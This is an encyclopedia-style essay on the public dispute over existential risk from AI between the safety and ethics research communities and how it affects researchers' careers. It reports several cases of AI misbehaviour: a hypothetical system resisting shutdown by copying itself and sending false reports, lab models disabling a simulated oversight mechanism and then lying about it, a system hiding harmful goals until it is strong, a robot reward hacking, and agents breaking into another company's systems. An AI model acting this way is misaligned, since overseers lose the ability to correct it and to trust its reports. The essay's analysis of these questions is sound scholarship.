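# The public debate over existential risk from AI and its effect on researchers' standing

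## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Since the 2010s, researchers have argued in public over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and whether saying so helps or harms work on the damage that AI systems already do. The participants come from computer science, philosophy, law and the social sciences. Company heads, politicians and journalists have joined them, especially since 2023. Many of these people compete for the same grants, posts and press coverage, so the dispute also affects their careers.

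An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, but writers also use the term more loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) would keep it mainly for extinction, but in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* they found writers on both sides who use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add that researchers who study present discrimination may call a threat existential when it endangers one person or one community. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk while agreeing on the facts.

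### Two routes to catastrophe, and the harms already here

Loss of control is the route that gets most attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Suppose a company hands its business to a system far more capable than its staff and tells it to raise profits. The managers notice that it is doing harm and try to switch it off. The system can't earn anything once it is off, so it has a reason to stop them, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or by sending the managers false reports.

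The example rests on several assumptions, which Swoboda and colleagues set out. The first is that people cannot specify exactly what they want. The next is that almost any final goal makes survival and resources useful as means, which the philosopher Bostrom named instrumental convergence. The others are that a system able to improve its own design could quickly outgrow human abilities, and that it could then foresee and defeat attempts to correct it. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and a system with other goals is "misaligned".

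*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. It also allows for a gradual loss, in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing AI systems could not cause a loss of control. Researchers had seen some elements of such behaviour in laboratories. Some models told to reach a goal at all costs disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The report's judgement predates July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

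The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which someone who intends harm gets the expertise from an AI system. A small group that could not make a dangerous virus unaided might get step-by-step laboratory help from a chatbot. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues had an AI system built for designing medicines generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and no chemical attack would plausibly kill everyone, so the argument that misuse could cause extinction relies on engineered pathogens that spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to assess how far a shortage of materials and skill still protects the public. In 2025, several developers nevertheless added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the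 models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons.

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, misinformation, surveillance and exploited labour. The older literature calls them near-term concerns. A firm that trains a hiring system on its own past decisions, for example, may get software that marks down applicants from groups it seldom hired. People also use AI to run scams and to make sexual images of others without their consent. Nobody doubts that these things happen, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how common or severe the scams and images are. This weakens the usual contrast between measured present harms and unmeasured future ones.

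### Who takes part

Most participants in the debate come from two research communities. One, AI safety, studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing accidents or catastrophe. Its typical problems are technical, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in the measure of success its designers gave it, or how people can supervise a machine that understands the task better than they do. Many of its members came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that funds a large part of AI safety. Some also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

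AI ethics studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed AI. It grew out of work on biased algorithms, the social study of science and applied ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, contrast how safety and ethics researchers explain a system's failure. Safety researchers often find a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers are more likely to find an old inequality that the system has encoded and spread, and to ask whose interests the goal represented.

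Other researchers doubt both the danger and the capabilities. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that the idea of AI systems getting out of control and destroying humanity was very unlikely and speculative. In 2023, Konstantine Arkoudas used a long list of reasoning mistakes by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to argue that it could not reason. The strength of such an argument against later models depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Better test scores alone would not settle Mitchell's doubt, which is about the larger scenario.

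Accelerationists want AI developed faster and fear that safety rules will delay or block its benefits. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, places the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun among them. "Doomer" is a label, usually hostile, that opponents give to people who think AI may well destroy humanity. The related slang term p(doom) means a person's own stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues report that critics across the spectrum dislike the term as subjective and unscientific.

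The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are hard to place in this debate. Häggström observes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning about extinction in 2023 and kept racing one another. Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. For example, a costly licence that a large company can easily afford may put a newcomer out of business.

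Alliances among these groups depend on the question. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, LeCun and Mitchell argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who are both prominent in raising concern about the risk. The teams might have been different for a motion about regulating AI companies. Häggström, who counts Mitchell as an AI ethicist, would rather see the ethics and safety groups unite against the accelerationists. The philosopher Émile Torres instead groups AI safety with accelerationism, arguing that both grew out of the same futurist movements.

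The two camps also overlap in membership. Carina Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, known for its interest in extreme and distant risks, when she co-wrote a paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society. She later joined Swoboda in examining the popular arguments against existential risk, and was a lead writer of the 2026 international report. Häggström is a mathematician who teaches and sits on committees in AI ethics but does most of his research on the safety side. Such people are not unusual. Roytburg and Miller sorted 4,564 authors with at least two relevant conference papers by the keywords in their work, and found that 51 per cent used vocabulary from both fields. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared convictions, but it does count against the idea that the camps are completely separate.

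### Why "near-term" and "long-term" confuse matters

For years people described the split as one between near-term and long-term concerns. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that this distinction mixes when a harm occurs, how certain it is and how large it is. They also separate when a technology arrives from when its effects are felt. An algorithm in use today, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. They place most of their own research roughly in this category, the long-term impacts of current systems, and think the two-way split has led others to neglect it.

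Someone who wants to work on the largest possible harms from AI usually has to accept more speculation than someone who studies harms that have already happened. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, favored solid evidence in 2015 when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had set foot.

This confusion has led to at least one well-known misdirected rebuttal. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom as one about how important and tractable the problem was to work on at that time.

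In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts by then expected the decisive advances within the decade, which is too soon to call long-term. Bristow and colleagues object that "near-term" can belittle people who work on discrimination by implying that they are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters the other side. They also object to "safety" and "ethics", because a wrongful arrest affects the safety of the person arrested and a duty to future generations is an ethical matter.

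### Three disagreements under one name

The debate is heated in large part because people conflate separate disagreements. One is whether the risk is real, which depends on the machines and the people who deploy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a loss of control would require systems that can undermine human oversight, tend to use that ability, and operate in an environment that allows it. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Laboratory tests, forecasts and incidents are relevant, but they can't settle what a system that does not yet exist would do.

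Whether the risk deserves priority depends partly on values. A person may accept that AI could end humanity and still put present harms first, because the catastrophe seems improbable, because nobody yet knows how to prevent it, or because the worst-off people alive today have a stronger claim to help. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, considers takeover by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he also says people must confront those problems urgently. A person can prioritize preventing extinction without accepting longtermism, because ordinary concern for people now living is enough if the danger falls within their lifetimes.

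People also disagree about whether speaking of extinction in public does any good. The distraction claim is that such talk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. This claim could be true or false whether or not the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues make the related point that companies may profit from the talk whether or not it is accurate, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful and a debate about the distant future leaves less room for discussing copyright and surveillance. Believers in the risk can also doubt the message. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument for AI safety but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public, because listeners may conclude that the matter can wait.

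### How researchers gain standing, and how to detect a change

A researcher's standing is how much colleagues, employers and funders trust their judgement. AI researchers first earn it by publishing, mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, and citations then indicate whether anyone has used the work. Grants pay for students and computing time. A university chair, a laboratory job or a seat on a government panel gives a researcher authority and the means to publish more. Press attention gives researchers influence over the public and ministers and can raise their standing outside the field, but it can also lower their standing among colleagues, who may take it for vanity.

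Public and academic standing have diverged in this dispute. Swoboda and colleagues remark that critics of the existential-risk view made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that rigorous academic versions of their arguments were scarce. So a critic could be famous for a position that had hardly gone through peer review.

Stories of damaged careers circulate on both sides. Bristow and colleagues record complaints from ethics researchers about professional penalties for raising algorithmic harms, and from safety researchers about punishment for voicing worries in good faith. They withheld some references to protect individuals, and thanked none of their helpers by name because the topic was sensitive. This is decent evidence that people felt exposed, but it doesn't show how many lost a post or a grant.

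Broader evidence includes surveys and funding records. Surveys can record what researchers say they believe and whether they say they hold back in public, but the people who answer may differ from those who do not, and a single survey cannot show a trend. Funding records show who received money, how much and when, but not what the donor would otherwise have done with it.

Co-authorship data show whom researchers work with, regardless of what they say about it. Roytburg and Miller preferred them to citations because a paper may cite another in order to attack it, whereas writing a paper together takes real engagement with a colleague's agenda. The usual measure is homophily, the share of links in a co-author network that join people of the same group. This share can be high even when people choose partners at random. If 90 per cent of authors belonged to one group, 82 per cent of links would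 still fall within groups (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a computer science study of race and gender in co-authorship, therefore compared the observed links with the number that random mixing would produce. Roytburg and Miller ran similar checks. Even a figure well above chance shows only that people work apart, and different training could explain that as well as hostility could.

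Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect. A researcher randomly assigns people to read about extinction or about something else, then asks how much they support action on present harms. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error must come from the reading. But survey answers do not show how a grant committee would decide. Comparing real budgets or news coverage before and after a famous warning gets closer to the decisions that matter, but it is hard to separate the warning's effect from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months before the best-known warnings, and raised interest in nearly everything to do with AI.

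## From a marginal worry to two research communities, 1965 to 2022

The fear that machines could take control is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machines able to think would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments). I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, later described more specifically how this could happen.

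### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines more intelligent than itself. Its successors could do the same, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

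Good also explained why anyone would pay for an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make more men in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but guessed that an ultraintelligent one could be built for about twice the price.

The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into premises, so that opponents could see which one they had to deny. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that people will build AI of at least human level, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards, and that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and grants that a nuclear war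 or a decision to stop the research could prevent all of it. He also admits that the argument assumes one can measure intelligence and compare it across systems, so a reader who rejects that assumption need not accept the argument.

The step from somewhat superhuman to vastly superhuman AI is the hardest to establish. If a machine designs better machines than people can, there is reason to expect the next generation to improve on it, but the improvement could be small. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first gain, and there is no explosion. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, growth continues. Chalmers adds speed to this second case. He imagines designers that need two years of their own working time to produce successors 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take two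 years, one year, six months and so on in calendar time, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Chalmers says physics rules out this infinity, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit.

Good began as an optimist, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat reports that Good had reversed this view by 1998, when he was 82. Barrat says Good wrote in a biographical note that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover. Barrat also complains that writers who quote the famous passage usually leave out the condition about docility. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it. The condition matters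 because it is the only part of the passage that deals with control.

### Why academic AI kept its distance

Few academics pursued Good's idea. Chalmers found that the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to found. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour put scholars off. The dates that proponents predicted probably discouraged them too. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

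Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, gives an explanation based more on professional concerns in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). He starts with the early forecasts that human-level machines were close. When these failed, interest in AI fell during what researchers call an "AI winter", and most of those who stayed in the field turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer and historian of AI, wrote that colleagues avoided pursuing human-level AI for fear of losing their respectability. Such work also did poorly by the usual standards of scientific merit, because nobody could test a machine that did not exist. Baum's account, drawn from reading, observation and conversations with both groups, is plausible, but he did not measure how much each motive mattered.

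In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel talked for months by email and telephone, then met in California in February 2009 for the *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. The 25 participants included Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both publicly dismissed the worry about existential risk a few years later.

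Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested turning attention to shorter-term challenges and telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were. But some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely one was. The panelists also saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

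The chairs published no vote or probabilities, so it is hard to tell how strong the scepticism was. They did report that AI scientists were openly calling progress somewhat disappointing, while the public had been reading books about the singularity. The panel's venue recalled a 1975 meeting at which biologists discussed the risks of modifying genes, but Horvitz and his colleagues did not feel the same pressure as the biologists, who had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research.

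For the shorter term, Horvitz and Selman listed privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and legal liability when an automated decision goes wrong. They also raised the possibility that criminals would use AI in malware, but said they knew of no case so far. In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers had set extinction aside as improbable, and its interim report did not mention discrimination, the problem around which much of AI ethics would later form.

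### 2014 to 2016: the worry finds an audience

Five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought outsiders' warnings too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, in the middle of this change. Besides the arguments about goals and resources, the book contains a warning that testing could miss harmful goals. A system with such goals might behave well while it is weak, because bad behaviour would get it switched off, and people might discover its goals only once it was too strong to stop. Baum credits the book's sober, philosophical tone with winning serious consideration for ideas that researchers had associated with science fiction.

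Famous people spread the message further. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek joined Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell in an article against complacency, and that December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said AI was probably the biggest existential threat. News reports often illustrated such remarks with killer robots. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) tried to correct this picture. It predicted human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, and warned that humanity might die as a side effect of what a machine was doing, not because the machine suddenly hated people. It argued that work should start early because the necessary research and coordination would take several decades.

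In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk paid for a first round of grants within days. The letter did not mention extinction, and an accompanying list of research topics ranged from unemployment, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons to the control of superintelligent machines. The text was broad enough for hundreds of AI researchers to sign, including LeCun and Bengio, who argued on opposite sides in Toronto eight years later. Researchers who signed were supporting the research, not necessarily Bostrom's views. But Hawking and Musk had also signed, and many newspapers reported the letter as another warning of catastrophe.

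Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the opposition its best-known line that year when he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies both that the problem is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone read it mainly as making the second claim. Russell answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His reply answers the first claim well, since companies were by then openly trying to build general AI, but it doesn't answer the second until someone can point to research worth doing now.

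Both sides also argued from prestige. The writer Ramez Naam had listed AI researchers who were not worried, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied with a list of those who were, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He included only professors at good universities with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists at large companies. Such a list refutes the claim that no serious researcher is concerned, but it can't show how common the concern is, because Alexander chose the researchers for their opinions.

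### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016 the AAAI sent the anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on the future of AI, describes the survey in its entry *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The survey repeated Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

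Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 chose "more than 25 years", and 20 chose "never". Etzioni published the results that September as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. They also pointed out that he had drawn conclusions about danger from predicted dates by calling anything more than 25 years away too distant to foresee. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni's reasoning wrongly implied that he was unconcerned. They compared the inference to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

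The answer options hid other differences. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years gave the same answer as one who expected it in 500, though the first might well want safety research to begin at once. More than half of the fellows did not reply, and nobody knows whether their views were similar to those of the fellows who did. The poll offers some evidence that few senior AI researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence before 2041. Dafoe and Russell noticed that it could also support the opposite headline, since three-quarters of the respondents thought superintelligence would come eventually.

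Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had cited. More than half of its respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The survey did measure opinion about the outcome, but only 29 of the 100 answered it, so it was a weak basis for claims about the whole field. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 included similar questions and went to many more researchers.

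They also argued from history. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to rely on eminent scientists when they rule out a technology, but Good's forecast for the twentieth century is an equally good reason not to rely on them when they predict one soon.

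Etzioni had quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom, who accepted, and repeated the apology in print below the reply. He still maintained that scientists should assess the risk with data and that his poll had provided some.

### An engineering version of the worry

An answer to Ng's doubt about useful work appeared in June 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Most of the six worked at Google's AI laboratory or OpenAI, and the others were at Stanford and Berkeley. They mentioned Bostrom's scenarios but thought researchers could discuss accidents productively, and more precisely, without them.

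"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot that learns from rewards as its running example. The designers reward it for moving a box across a room, and it knocks over a vase because the reward doesn't account for the vase. The paper calls this a negative side effect. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may learn to switch off its camera, which the paper calls reward hacking. A robot that must throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost telephones can't ask a person about every object, so it has to learn from rare checks. This is the problem of scalable oversight. The fourth problem is safe exploration, because a robot that learns by trial and error should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The fifth is distributional shift, because habits learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

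Each of these resembles, on a small scale, something in the older argument. A robot that covers its own camera to score well is like a superintelligence that deceives its overseers, and both result from a measure of success that differs from what the designers wanted. But a student can build the robot in simulation, count the vases it breaks and compare two remedies. Reviewers can then judge the result by ordinary standards, whatever they think of Bostrom's arguments. This gave researchers something to test, which removed the main professional obstacle that Baum describes. It also let people work on safety without declaring a belief about extinction, and some had no such belief.

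In an interview that Baum cites, Amodei said he considered the problems relevant to both present and future systems, and reported praise from people in both camps, though he was describing the reception of his own paper. The paper's approach is risky, because a remedy that works on a simulated robot may fail on a system clever enough to recognise the remedy. It also leaves out questions that an ethics researcher would ask, such as who decided to replace the cleaners.

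OpenAI, founded in December 2015, and Google's DeepMind then both built teams for technical safety research. In 2021 Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Effective altruists paid for much of the work outside the companies, though they lost one large source of money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### AI ethics becomes a field

The attention given to Musk and Bostrom annoyed people who were studying software already in use. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", an early and much-quoted statement of the distraction claim. She wrote that Musk and Bostrom's warnings had drawn millions of dollars and led to many conferences, while designers were building sexism and racism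 into the systems that sort people. Baum (2016) reported that many in the AI community reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence and considered it irrelevant at best.

One of Crawford's examples came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had examined software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company that sold it replied that a high score meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

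Both statements could be true, and mathematicians soon showed why. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, with 50 future reoffenders in one and 20 in the other. The software flags 80 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people and is wrong about 10 of the 50 who would not have reoffended, or 20 per cent. In the second it flags 20 people and is wrong about 4 of 80, or 5 per cent. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although the score is equally reliable for both. Someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters more, even if the engineering improves.

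Researchers working on fairness, accountability and transparency had met since 2014 at workshops attached to machine-learning conferences. In 2018 they started their own conference, now called FAccT. It brought together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists and gave them a place to publish peer-reviewed work.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) presented *Gender Shades* there in its first year. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and used them to test gender-recognition software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst error rate was 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, a gap hidden by the companies' average figures.

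The study was small enough to repeat, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) did so in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of about 31 per cent for the same group. That contrast makes it likely that the audit caused the improvement, though before-and-after figures from a few companies can't prove it. Ethics researchers could thus point to a harm, a measurement and an improvement within about a year, which nobody working on superintelligence could do. However, more accurate face analysis may make surveillance more effective, so some critics would rather ban certain uses than see them improved.

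### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading an AI ethics team at Google and had written a paper with several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, were getting too big. Training them used a lot of energy, and the poor countries most exposed to climate change were unlikely to benefit much. The training text came from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, and there was too much of it for anyone to check. The "parrot" of the title is a model that strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, so they may trust the output too much.

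If that description is right, it is evidence against the idea that such models understand anything, but they could still be dangerous. Chalmers had anticipated the issue when he defined machine intelligence by behaviour alone. He argued that superhuman outputs would transform the world whether or not a mind produced them. The paper's warnings were mainly about energy use, bias and misplaced trust, and did not depend on what models understand.

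Managers at Google told Gebru in November 2020 either to withdraw the paper or to take the names of Google employees off it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that she would agree a date for leaving if the company would not meet her conditions. She also emailed a group for women at Google and their allies to complain about how the company treated her and about its diversity efforts. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited that email as conduct unfit for a manager.

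Gebru said that Google had fired her. She said she had not resigned, but had only named conditions and offered to discuss a leaving date, and that managers had silenced work critical of a technology important to the company's business. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned and that Google had accepted her resignation. He wrote that the team had sent the paper for internal review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also thought the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

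The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree over whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation, and over why the review was so strict. Testimony from Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, favours Gebru on the second point. He said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. One researcher's experience does not establish the company's motive, and Dean's complaint about missing literature could be fair even if Google enforced the rule selectively. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff and promised to review what had happened, but did not say that Google had fired her.

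FAccT published the paper in March 2021, and the publicity brought it far more readers than a conference paper normally gets. Gebru founded an independent research institute that December. Her case is among the best-documented examples of a researcher losing a job after criticising AI, and her criticism concerned present harms rather than extinction. The case gave many in AI ethics a reason to distrust any research agenda that large AI companies were happy to fund.

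### Early attempts at reconciliation

While the two communities were growing apart, a few people proposed ways to bring them together. In 2018, Baum called people who stress present systems "presentists" and people who stress radical future systems "futurists", but argued that a different division was more useful. It separated "intellectualists", who build AI because it is interesting, from "societalists", who care how it affects society. Crawford and Bostrom would both be societalists, with reason to work together against colleagues who thought the consequences of AI were not their responsibility.

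He suggested three joint projects. The first was to make concern for society a normal part of being an AI researcher. The second was technical work useful at any level of capability, such as *Concrete Problems*. Baum had earlier illustrated such work with a military drone that must not kill civilians and a stock-trading superintelligence that must not attack people, since both could do harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The third was policy, where he thought governments lacked technical expertise and companies were outbidding them for staff. He advised starting with present harms because researchers and politicians already cared about them.

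Baum thought both groups would benefit, but part of his reasoning favours the futurists. He expected that some researchers who took up present harms would then reflect on ethics and come to care about future generations. A presentist could fairly read that as a plan to recruit for the futurists. His scheme also works best where the two groups' interests coincide. It offers less guidance to a funder with one grant and two good applicants, one studying biased sentencing and the other superintelligence.

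In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, left the two groups as they were and gave each a reason to read the other's work. They told those who study distant risks that today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape long-term outcomes, and argued that those who study immediate problems could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Their modest proposal is easier to accept than Baum's because nobody has to join a new faction, but for the same reason it gives people who think the other group's subject is imaginary little cause to change their minds.

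In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone tried to change how researchers described themselves. They charted institutions by the capability of the AI systems studied and the time horizon of the effects. They placed the AI Now Institute, which Crawford had co-founded, under present systems and immediate effects. They placed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI at the long-term end for effects but across the whole range of capabilities, so calling it a "long-term" institute hides its work on current systems.

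They asked researchers to say which of these dimensions they meant, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and find out why other people's priorities differed. They praised Dafoe for stating in a 2018 research agenda that he was focusing on extreme risks, though they wished he had given more of his reasons. Being this explicit would help researchers who disagree about how rapid progress will be, because they could then look for evidence. It would help less with disagreements over values, since researchers could understand each other better and still want to fund different work.

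Each of the three proposals had at least one author at an institute concerned with existential or global catastrophic risk. The invitations therefore came largely from one side, though this does not make the proposals wrong. After December 2020, many of the people invited had a new reason to be wary.

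## 2023: warnings of extinction reach the public

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. That spring the argument over extinction became front-page news, beginning with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's non-profit.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dated the letter 22 March and published it on 28 March. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Under the proposal, products already on sale and most AI research could continue.

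During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to agree on safety rules, with independent auditors to check them. The full text, which Daily Nous reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also contains requests for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. The word "extinction" does not appear. The nearest passages are two questions about whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Two others concern propaganda and the automation of jobs.

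More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, among them Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but nobody from OpenAI did. The first version of the list also contained false signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Bill Gates, LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter before it was ready and added names maliciously. It removed the false signatures and began checking new ones, but Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* and other reports had already publicized the forgeries.

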